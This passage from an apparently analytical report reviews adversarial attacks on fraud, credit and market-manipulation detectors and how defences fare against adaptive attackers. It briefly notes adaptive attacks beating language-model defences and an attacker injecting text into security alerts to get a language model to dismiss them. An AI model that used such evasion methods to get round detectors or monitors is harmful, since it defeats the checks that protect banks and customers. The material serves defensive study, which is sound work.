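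Outsiders can reuse the methods but cannot reproduce the results. A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from naming the fields in the overdraft model or publishing its rules. They released their code with Lending Club loans as a substitute, but success on those loans would not confirm that the bank's model is safe. Feedzai's payment data are also proprietary, and most of the researchers worked for the company and were testing its own method. These are not reasons to dismiss the result, but only people with access to the data can check it for the kind of error that the published figures revealed in the Lending Club studies.

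Simonetto (2024) continued the work with BGL BNP Paribas in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, which reports that adversarial training combined with synthetic data can make the bank's models more robust. The bank had also found that changes in the data reduce a model's performance, so much that an unsupervised system would need complete re-engineering every year. A hardened model would lose performance in the same way, so a good test result from one year does not guarantee protection in the next.

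Retraining also takes time, because the bank must wait for correct labels and then validate the new model, partly by hand. Simonetto compared 17 ways of deciding when to retrain and found that studies that ignore these delays overestimate the benefit, and that including the delays changed which method was best. The retraining loops of Ghamizi and Melo and their colleagues have the correct labels from the start, but a bank facing a new kind of manipulation may not learn for weeks which payments to train on.

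## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

A bank that retrains its model on last month's manipulations gains little if the attackers have already changed their methods. Most stress tests leave this problem out, because the tester chooses the attacks in advance and does not adapt them to the defence. Kapdi (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, ran ten types of attack on fraud classifiers. Kapdi also hardened the classifiers with TRADES and trained another model to recognise which type of attack was in use, but an attacker who learns about this defence can look for a type outside those ten.

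A fixed list of attacks can overstate robustness even if the attacker uses only attacks on the list. Suppose each of ten attacks gets 5% of bad loans approved. Robust accuracy would be 95% against each attack, but if each works on different loans, an attacker who tries all ten gets half of the bad loans approved. Developers also tend to adjust a defence until the listed attacks fail, and the list is then no longer an independent test.

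### Defences that failed against informed attackers

Image recognition has the longest record of adaptive testing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked ten detectors of manipulated images under three assumptions: the attacker does not know that the detector exists, knows everything about it, or knows its design but has to train a copy.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against an attacker who knew how they worked. Five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. One of the ten was a digit classifier with an eleventh class for manipulated images. It caught 98.5% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know about the extra class. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the eleven-class model directly, they succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

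Other defences seemed to withstand strong attacks because they hid the gradient that those attacks follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some included a step whose output changes in jumps, which leaves no useful gradient. Some added randomness, so the gradient changed from one calculation to the next. Others ran such long computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

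Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with smooth approximations, averaged the gradient over many random draws and reformulated the long computations. Under these attacks, six of the seven defences kept accuracy of only 0% to 9%. The seventh, which was tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. Boosted trees also have jumps, so a failed gradient attack on a lender's XGBoost model is no evidence that the model is robust.

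By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to break all thirteen of the defences they chose, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. Many developers had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried, but each required a close study of the defence. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

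*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar result for language models, where stronger adaptive attacks also got past published defences.

### Why adversarial training lasted longer

Athalye and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened with PGD. The network kept 47% accuracy, close to the 45.8% its developers had measured.

Adversarial training already includes an opponent that adapts, since the developer designs each attack against the current model. Another of the nine defences did not do this. Its developers computed strong attacks on one model, added them to the training data of a second and otherwise used only single-step attacks. The second model kept an accuracy of 15%, although the attack budget was only about half as large. PGD training also leaves the gradient usable, so the developer's own tests are less likely to give misleading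 results.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the extra defence stops the training attack from finding input changes that fool the model, the model never learns to resist them.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the performance of adversarial training as poor, but still includes it among the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attack.

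### An attacker that learns from refusals

Few studies in finance use an attacker that learns. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) trains one with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn rewards. Each action is a simulated fraudulent card payment. The program chooses some fields, such as the amount, but can't change others, and it may lack access to the aggregates of past payments. It earns 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if the detector blocks it.

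This attacker knows much less than the thief in the study by Carminati and colleagues, who used malware to read the victim's past transfers. It may know in general terms how the detector works, but it has no access to its training data, parameters or scores. It also can't practise, because every query is a real fraud attempt and it may lose the card if one is refused.

The targets were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejects extreme values. On simulated card payments, both models caught about 82% of ordinary frauds. Lunghi and colleagues report average success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 frauds, from which one can calculate the approximate rate at each stage:

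| Detector | Fields the attacker controls | Frauds 1–300 | Frauds 301–1,000 | Frauds 1,001–4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 15% | 46% | 88% |
| Random forest | All except the aggregates | 24% | 25% | 29% |
| Neural network | All | 72% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural network | All except the aggregates | 80% | 99% | 98% |

The random forest withstood the attack only when the attacker couldn't influence the aggregates for the card and the payment terminal. The neural network failed whether or not the attacker could influence them, and slightly more often when the attacker controlled fewer fields, probably because the attacker then had less to learn. A firm could not have predicted this difference between the models from their performance on ordinary frauds.

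The attacker had to learn from the detector's outputs to beat the network. A simpler attacker, which ignored those outputs and imitated a sample of genuine payments, got at most 33% of its frauds past the network when it could not control the aggregates. It got 26% past the forest, about the same share as the learning attacker.

In the tests on the European card data, Lunghi and colleagues put three quarters of the fields beyond the attacker's control. The average success rate over 4,000 frauds was 64% to 69% against the forest and 96% against the network. Because the data are anonymised, they had to pick those fields at random, so these figures are a weaker guide to what a real fraudster could do.

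The simulation helps the attacker in some ways. The attacker gets immediate answers, faces a detector that never changes, and can keep going for 4,000 frauds. When the attacker controlled every field, the forest blocked about 255 of its first 300 attempts, and a real fraudster could have lost 255 cards as a result. The test also favours the defender in one respect. Half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, and the published precision and recall imply that the detectors flagged about 4% of genuine payments, far more than a bank with the staff to inspect 1% could handle.

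Lunghi and colleagues measured how quickly an attacker can learn to beat an ordinary detector. They did not harden either model, and they left defences for future work.

### A market manipulator and a detector in turn

In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman let both the manipulator and the detector learn. The manipulator practises spoofing in a simulated market. It buys shares, places large buy orders that it does not intend to fill, and sells once other traders have pushed up the price. The detector has to distinguish the manipulator's orders from those of a market maker, a trader who routinely offers both to buy and to sell.

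1. The detector learns to separate spoofing from market making.
2. A neural network learns to rewrite the manipulator's orders so that the detector takes them for a market maker's. A penalty keeps the rewritten orders close to the originals, in order to preserve their effect on prices.
3. The detector trains again, on the original orders and all the rewritten ones so far.
4. The manipulator learns to evade the new detector, and the cycle continues.

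The simulator then replays the market with the rewritten orders and everything else unchanged. This measures how the fake orders affect the price, which recorded market data could not show. The table gives results for 2,048 test cases.

| Strategy | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining | Share of original price effect | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | – | 100% | 100% | 411 |
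| First adaptation | 0.6% | 100% | 50% | 362 |
| Second adaptation | 0% | 100% | 30% | 310 |
| Third adaptation | 0% | 100% | 22% | 303 |
| Same trading plan without spoofing | – | – | 0% | 324 |

Training on earlier manipulations did not protect the detector against the next one, which evaded it almost completely until the detector was retrained. But each change that evaded detection also made the manipulation less effective, and by the second adaptation spoofing earned no more than the same trading plan without spoofing. The fake orders had also become riskier, because other traders accepted more of them.

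The manipulator may have lost profit partly because Wang and Wellman trained it to evade detection while changing its orders as little as possible, and not directly to make a profit or affect prices. They acknowledge that a cleverer adaptation might retain more of the effect. They also do not report training another manipulator against the last detector, so that detector's 100% detection rate covers only strategies it was trained on.

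*Hide-and-Shill* (2025), a later study of market manipulation, tested a detector of manipulative posts about crypto-assets on a fixed set of 1,000 posts written by a language model to avoid the usual keywords. The detector missed 108 posts, while the next-best detector missed 311. Because the set was fixed, the experiment does not show how many posts would get through once the writer had seen the detector's verdicts.

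### Hardened fraud models in 2026

Developers harden some new fraud detectors from the start. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, describes one that trains on signed-gradient changes to amounts, times and text. Two other 2026 studies come closer to testing such models against an attacker who adapts.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, ran two strong attacks on neural networks trained on the IEEE-CIS payments. The first, AutoAttack, combines several methods. The second, Square Attack, needs no gradients and used up to 1,000 queries. The *F1 score* in the table combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is the best possible.

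| Training | F1 without attack | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 98% | 97% |
| Hardened on FGSM | 0.52 | 97% | 96% |
| Hardened on PGD | 0.60 | 54% | 54% |
| Hardened with TRADES | 0.59 | 49% | 48% |
| GAMER | 0.80 | 41% | 28% |

Training on PGD nearly halved the success rate of both attacks. Hidden gradients can't explain the improvement against Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. However, F1 on unaltered payments fell by more than a quarter. Training on FGSM lowered F1 even more and gave almost no protection, much as Mądry and colleagues had found for images with a large perturbation budget.

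Tan and colleagues propose GAMER, which combines one model that uses all the fields with another that randomly ignores some, especially those that are easy to falsify. If the first model accepts a payment but the two scores differ too much, GAMER flags possible manipulation and uses the second model's score. Athalye and colleagues overcame this kind of randomness by averaging over many draws. GAMER's main experiments include no attack designed to average over draws or to keep the two scores close, so its results may be too favourable.

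Tan and colleagues also had records of real attackers who had adapted. In January 2023, fraudsters found flaws in a large online payment company's detector and falsified their transactions to exploit them, which doubled the company's loss rate that month. The researchers trained new models on payments from October and November 2022 and tested them on payments from December and January. An ordinary TabNet network had an F1 score of 0.550. Four kinds of adversarial training scored between 0.516 and 0.583, and GAMER scored 0.683.

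Adversarial training therefore did little against real manipulation, although it had helped against simulated attacks. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the attack budget, since real fraudsters can change a field by as much as they can afford. But the fraudsters had adapted to the company's existing detector and had never faced any of the new models, so GAMER might lose some of its lead once they had studied it.

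The paper's headline improvement of 67.5% in F1 is the average daily gain for a boosted-tree model. Over the whole period, that model's F1 rose by 25%, from 0.534 to 0.666. The labels came from customers' complaints, so unreported frauds count as genuine payments.

In *ProFraudGuard*, Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026) of Amazon trained a detector of fraudulent business registrations against a language model that generated them. The language model was rewarded for registrations that the detector accepted. The reward also favoured new patterns and a valid format, and discouraged copies of genuine customers. The two models took turns training for six rounds. The detector's PR-AUC fell by almost 11% early on, as the language model learned to evade detection, but later recovered.

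The researchers tested the result on about 18,000 registrations from a later month, labelled by investigators:

| Detector | PR-AUC | Precision among the riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on past registrations | 0.47 | 86% |
| Trained further with a fixed set of invented frauds | 0.38 | 83% |
| Trained against the adapting language model | 0.59 | 91% |

The detector got worse when trained on the fixed set but improved when trained against an opponent that responded to it. Adaptation may not be the only reason, because many of the fixed examples had formatting faults and lacked variety, problems that the rewards corrected in the other set. Singh and colleagues also report that the system found 21.5% more fraud than earlier controls over one week. The detector trained only on past registrations accounts for 18.5 percentage points of that increase, and adversarial training added the other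 3.

The later registrations are a good test of whether the detector works on real fraud. But Singh and colleagues did not report training a new language model against the finished detector, so nobody knows how long it would take to evade it.

No published study of credit or payment models appears to have tested a hardened model against an attacker who is free to study it and redesign the attack in response. Paladini and colleagues came close by giving their attacker an exact copy of the hardened detector, but the attacker never switched to hijacking the victim's own transfers, a method the training had not covered. Melo and colleagues ran a new attack on each version of their model, but used the same list of changes as in training. Wang and Wellman trained new manipulators against hardened detectors, and the detectors caught none of them, but the experiment took place in a simulated market.

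### What a sound adaptive test requires

The tester has to compute new attacks against the hardened model. The Lending Club study by Niewzwaag and colleagues apparently omitted this step. The attacks must also produce records that follow the same rules as real ones, without changing fixed fields. Zeng and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks do not fully show whether an attacker under those limits can evade a fraud detector.

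If the firm uses a separate detector of manipulation, the attack has to aim at passing both models at once. Suppose the firm blocks a payment when its fraud score reaches 0.5 or its manipulation score reaches 0.6. An attack that minimises the sum of the scores would prefer a payment with scores of 0.1 and 0.7, which the detector blocks, to one with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, which passes. The tester would find few successes and wrongly conclude that the detector works. A better quantity to minimise is

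max(fraud score − 0.5, manipulation score − 0.6)

which is negative only if the payment passes both checks. It is 0.1 for the blocked payment and −0.05 for the one that passes. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective *consistent*, because a better value always means a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations lacked one, so even a perfect search could have failed.

At least one attack should work without gradients. Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a gradient-free attack beats a white-box one, when a single-step attack beats one with many steps, or when random guessing succeeds where a gradient attack fails. Similar caution applies to the random forest in the Lending Club experiments of Djilani and colleagues, where attacks transferred from a neural network did far more damage than a direct search against the forest.

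The attack's success rate should also rise with its budget. If it levels off early, as in Fok and colleagues' card-fraud experiment, the attack may have stopped working. With an unlimited budget, an attack on an image model should succeed every time. On a loan model, even a perfect attack's success rate can level off below 100%, because a bad credit-bureau record may lead to refusal whatever the applicant states. If the attacker can change only a few features, the tester can check the attack by trying combinations of their values. Four fields with 20 values each give 160,000 combinations per application, and the attack should succeed on every application for which at least one combination works.

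These checks can expose a bad test, but they can't prove that a model is safe, because that would require ruling out every attack. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that gradients can be hidden without producing the usual signs.

### Measures that slow an attacker down

Adaptive tests often give the simulated attacker more knowledge and more attempts than a real fraudster has. Lunghi and colleagues accept that anyone might in principle obtain a bank's secrets, but doubt that fraudsters could do so on a large scale. A firm can also use measures outside the model to make it slower and more expensive for attackers to learn how the model behaves. The evidence for these measures varies, and each has drawbacks.

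**Limits on attempts.** In the FRAUD-RLA experiment, a limit of 300 frauds would have protected the random forest fairly well but not the neural network, which accepted 72% of them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) also reports fast learning, in an experiment where an attacker adds text to computer-security alerts and sees only a language model's verdict. Of the attacks that the model had not already dismissed as harmless, the attacker got 22% dismissed on the first attempt and 56% within eight. The model called the case malicious in more than 80% of the attempts, so repeated probing can itself reveal an attack.

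A limit on attempts per card does little against someone with hundreds of stolen cards. The firm has to link attempts across cards, for example by device or merchant, and may then block honest customers who use the same device or merchant.

Withholding a model's scores is not enough to stop attackers from adapting, since FRAUD-RLA learned from yes-or-no answers alone. Delaying the answers might help more, but Lunghi and colleagues left that for future work. A lender can wait a day before replying to an application, at some inconvenience to honest borrowers, but a shop needs to know at once whether a card payment has gone through.

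**Undisclosed features.** FRAUD-RLA provides evidence that an attacker's ability to change features matters more than whether the attacker can see them. When the attack couldn't change the aggregates in the simulated payments, its success rate against the random forest was 28% over 4,000 frauds, whether or not it could see them. The simulator generates the aggregates independently of each other, so knowing them is less useful than it might be in practice. But Carminati and colleagues also found that keeping a bank's aggregates secret gave little protection.

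Secrecy looks more promising in markets. Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, studied hiding part of the order book, the list of outstanding offers. They designed spoofers that probed for the hidden information and found that the effort and risk exceeded the gains. However, honest traders can't see the hidden offers either.

Wang and Wellman's detector caught every known strategy after each retraining. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (2018) cites similar work on card fraud by Zeager and colleagues, whose classifiers did better when retrained against a model of the adversary than when left unchanged. Both results depend on having correctly labelled examples of the new attack, which a bank may lack for weeks. Singh and colleagues avoid some of this delay by generating examples themselves and retraining in a batch at the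 end of the day.

**Changing the model unpredictably.** *Moving Target Defense in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) discusses a system that switches among several classifiers so that the attacker can't learn any one of them. The firm then catches less ordinary fraud because it doesn't always use its best model. If three models catch 80%, 76% and 72% of ordinary frauds, using each a third of the time catches 76% instead of 80%. The attacker can also look for payments that all the models accept. This may not be hard, since attacks carried over well between Fok and colleagues' two models.

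Investigators usually see only the most suspicious payments, so a fraud that gets a low score never reaches them. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that fraudsters don't need to make payments look normal to a person. A firm could review some approved payments at random, but it would find very little fraud. If 150 manipulated frauds got through among a million payments, a random check of 1,000 payments would cost $5,000 at $5 each and have only about a 14% chance of including any of them. Random checks suit lending better. If 5% of applicants misstate their income, checking 100 applicants should find about five who did.

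Review can also limit the damage after an alarm by blocking the account before a thief like the one in the study by Carminati and colleagues can send more transfers. But a false alarm may lock out an honest customer.

Tan and colleagues report that deploying GAMER raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20% and reduced daily attack attempts by 10% to 20%. According to regulatory data they cite, the attackers moved to other payment platforms. Randomly selecting fields added about 10% to training time, whereas PGD training took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training.

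## Evidence from deployed systems and supervision

The attackers in nearly all of these experiments are programs. People may try less hard, or think of changes that no program would, and they respond to money. The best evidence on how people behave comes from a field experiment in Kenya, followed by a few accounts of real attacks.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi the role of attacker by paying them according to how they used their phones. They compared a standard rule for setting the payments with one designed to anticipate manipulation.

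Their app imitated those of lenders that score borrowers by their phone habits. By one estimate from 2018, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from such a lender. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app guessed other characteristics, such as income or intelligence, from more than 1,000 measures of phone use. The experiment had three parts:

1. In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use, and the app recorded people's ordinary habits.
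2. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. This measured how readily people change each habit.
3. In the final part, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it took for high earners, for example. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the standard or the robust rule, and to a secret or a disclosed version of it.

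Participants who faced a disclosed rule saw its formula and a calculator with sliders, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). They knew as much about the rule as a white-box attacker would.

#### How the robust rule works

Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing a habit grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, a person who adds m units gains

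β × m − ½ × c × m²

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The gain is largest when m = β/c. With money in US cents, they estimated c at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. A rule that pays half a cent for each would therefore lead the average person to send about 14 extra texts but make only one extra call.

A standard rule minimises the squared error on people's ordinary habits. The robust rule minimises it on the habits people would adopt in response to the rule:

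average of [ y − α − β × (x + β/c) ]²

Here y is the payment a person should receive, x is the person's ordinary behaviour and α is a constant. As in strategic classification, the designer moves first and allows for how people will respond. Adjusting α would correct for the response if everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount. The harm comes from differences between people, because someone who texts a lot to earn money then looks like someone who ordinarily texts a lot. People at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

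The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful inputs. The table shows the payments and deductions under each rule when used to predict income.

| Behaviour | Difficulty of changing it (c) | Standard rule, cents each | Robust rule, cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
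| Call made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters but keeps most of the weight on calls. Adversarial training also shifts weight away from mutable features, but here the researchers measured the cost of each change instead of assuming an attack budget.

#### What happened when people responded

The next table shows the root mean squared error in the weekly payment across all the characteristics the app predicted.

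| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary habits, no reward for changing them | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule was slightly less accurate on people's ordinary behaviour, as robust models often are on unmanipulated data. Once people knew the rules, its error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, the errors were $3.68 and $3.48, but with only 90 and 74 weekly observations, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

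Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. Both figures are relative to the standard rule's error when secret. Disclosure raised the robust rule's error by 11% relative to its own error when secret.

Secrecy worked fairly well in this experiment. When people did not know the rule, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. With disclosure, 75% went in the right direction, although few of the individual estimates were statistically significant. But participants had little chance to learn, because each challenge lasted about a week and nobody who had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic later faced a secret rule for it. A fraudster who can keep trying has a much better chance of learning the rule.

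The cost model correctly predicted that the robust rule would have a smaller error than the disclosed standard rule, but it overestimated the difference. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule, when the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. A lender that used such a model to decide whether hardening is worthwhile could greatly overestimate the benefit.

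The rules were also simple, with at most three behaviours each, and phone use was a weak predictor to begin with. Ten measures together explained under 3% of the variation in income, so paying everyone the same amount would have been only slightly less accurate. The experiment did not include boosted trees or adversarial training of the kind tested on Lending Club loans. It shows that anticipating real people's manipulation can improve a rule, but its 11% gain is weak evidence of how many more bad loans a hardened credit model would refuse.

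The researchers also had to use preliminary cost estimates, and the robust rules contained a small error until January 2020. They calculate that the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

#### Measuring costs without an experiment

Few lenders could pay 1,557 people to manipulate a model, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for changing their phone use. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. The cost model predicted that, for income, a rule built from the guesses would still achieve about four fifths of the improvement expected from a rule built from measured costs, but that it would achieve none for intelligence. Nobody tested the survey-based rules on participants.

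The experiment observed people for many weeks, whereas a loan applicant may apply only once. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen week of payments per person and averaged the results over many draws, they estimated similar costs. A lender would have only one draw, so its estimates would be less certain.

The usual alternative is to retrain the model as people learn to manipulate it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, Björkegren and colleagues simulated this retraining for a rule whose most informative input is also the easiest to change.

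| Rule | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3,961 |
| Standard, retrained once | 626 |
| Standard, retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Standard, retrained 100 times | 2.1 |
| Robust, with the true costs | 1.9 |
| Robust, with badly estimated costs | 10.8 |
| Robust, with badly estimated costs, retrained twice | 2.5 |

The example was chosen to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the size of the errors is not typical. It still shows why a lender might combine the two approaches. Even poor cost estimates avoid the worst early rounds, and retraining then corrects much of what they got wrong. The retrained rules in the table learned from all past rounds. A rule retrained only on the latest round kept switching between too much and too little weight on the manipulated input and never settled.

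### What real attackers do

Lenders that use phone data have also faced more determined attackers. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a scammer who spent several months studying which loans a lender approved. The scammer used 30 SIM cards to generate different data, worked out the lender's rules, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. This was a black-box attack by trial and error, much like the one that FRAUD-RLA automates. A limit on attempts per SIM card would not have stopped it. The brief account does not explain how the lender's model worked or which details mattered.

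Tan and colleagues describe a better-documented attack from January 2023, in which fraudsters doubled a payment company's loss rate. The case shows that evasion can be expensive for a firm, but not how the fraudsters found the flaws. They may have used a substitute model, an insider's tip or guesswork.

The losses in incidents like these show that attacks succeeded, whereas a developer's claim that its product stops attacks depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it. Tan and colleagues, who designed GAMER, report a figure of this kind, a fall of 10% to 20% in daily attempts after the system was deployed.

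#### Simple tricks against a phishing detector

Outside finance, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the records of a working commercial system for signs of sophisticated evasion. The system detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. It uses several image classifiers and sends the pages it classifies with low confidence to human analysts.

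In July 2022, the system processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. They then worked out which trick or tricks the attackers had used on each page.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
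| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |

Less common tricks included patterned backgrounds and misspelt login words such as "Passwrd". None of these tricks requires computing a model's gradients, and phishers have used similar methods for decades to prevent software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers prefer low-effort methods that work, but acknowledge that they cannot be certain how any particular page was made.

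Gradient attacks would have been hard to find in this study. It examined pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed an attack that made the detector confidently accept a page. The visual check could also have missed changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and often cause trouble, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are absent.

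Public incident records have a similar gap. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database when it held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A bank has little reason to publish how someone fooled its fraud model, and it may never discover the attack.

#### Does it matter that attackers don't use gradients?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, and argues that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit for these detectors. One of its reasons is that outsiders are not meant to be able to query an intrusion detector. That applies less to finance, where every card payment and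 loan application gets an answer.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more broadly for managing the risk through the design of the whole system. It reviews attacks on machine-learning models that have been presented as real and argues that some would not achieve the attacker's goal. In others, academics fooled a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would have a reason to. Fraud is an exception to this argument because a fraudulent payment that gets past the model earns the attacker money immediately.

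The absence of gradient attacks therefore weakens the case for FGSM training, which had no clear benefit for Paladini and colleagues anyway. It does not weaken the case for training on their imitated frauds or Feedzai's altered payments, because a thief could produce those without any mathematics. Gradient attacks are still useful in a stress test because they quickly find weaknesses that a fraudster may find by chance.

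#### Time, skill and other layers of defence

Researchers often measure the difficulty of a black-box attack by how many queries it needs. A 2021 competition analysed by Apruzzese and colleagues shows why this measure can mislead. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors without looking any different. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

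The winning team of two used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, after waiting to see how its rivals did and using expertise to change the pages by hand. The third-place entrant worked alone and used nearly twice as many queries, but finished in 12 days. The team that used 9,982 queries probably automated the work and spent little effort on it. A bank that limits queries therefore hinders automated attackers much more than patient experts.

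Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's defence against spam, which shows how little a real defence may depend on one model. Facebook checks in turn whether a program is operating the account, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether its behaviour resembles a spammer's, and only then whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which check blocked them. If an account looks suspicious at one stage, Facebook can also tighten the limits at another.

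Payment firms have comparable layers, such as device checks, spending limits and cardholder confirmation. A test of the fraud model alone can therefore overstate how much money a thief could steal. It can also miss a weakness, because a thief who hijacks the victim's device passes several layers at once.

### What practitioners report

Several surveys summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that firms have given evasion a low priority. In 2020, most of the 28 companies surveyed did not know how to respond to attacks on their models and worried mainly about poisoning. In 2021, developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022, many of the hundreds of practitioners surveyed saw no reason to adopt countermeasures.

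This choice may reflect sensible priorities as well as ignorance. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that many of the more common attacks already got past detection and deserved attention first. He also thought that an attacker's resources go mainly into building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than into computing any single attack.

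Research has not always helped practitioners judge the risk. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences presented at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 89% considered only neural networks, 63% used images, and only 20% included an experiment on a real system. Little of this work would have applied to a lender with a boosted-tree model.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined what access outsiders have to the models that firms use. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, while 34.6% described one that gave the access needed for a black-box attack.

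They also asked how many queries an outsider could make:

| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 16% |

The remaining 19% or so did not answer. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few firms set a limit in that range. But about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, so the 4.8% figure understates how many systems such attacks were possible against. An attacker facing one of the stricter systems would have to use a substitute model or make very few attempts.

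These percentages measure access, and a system that accepts queries may still withstand an attack. They are also limited evidence about banks, because only 4.8% of the respondents, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance. The survey also predates the spread of AI agents that can automate much of the probing. None of these surveys reports the share of banks that test their credit or fraud models for evasion.

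### The UK debate on AI stress tests

In February 2025, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who oversee financial policy, opened an inquiry that covered AI testing. It received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee published its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. By then, more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026).

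The Committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach. It asked the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, to run stress tests specifically for AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The proposal therefore concerned market behaviour, not whether an applicant can fool a lender.

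Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She rejected the "wait and see" description but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are useful for understanding AI. She described three kinds of work.

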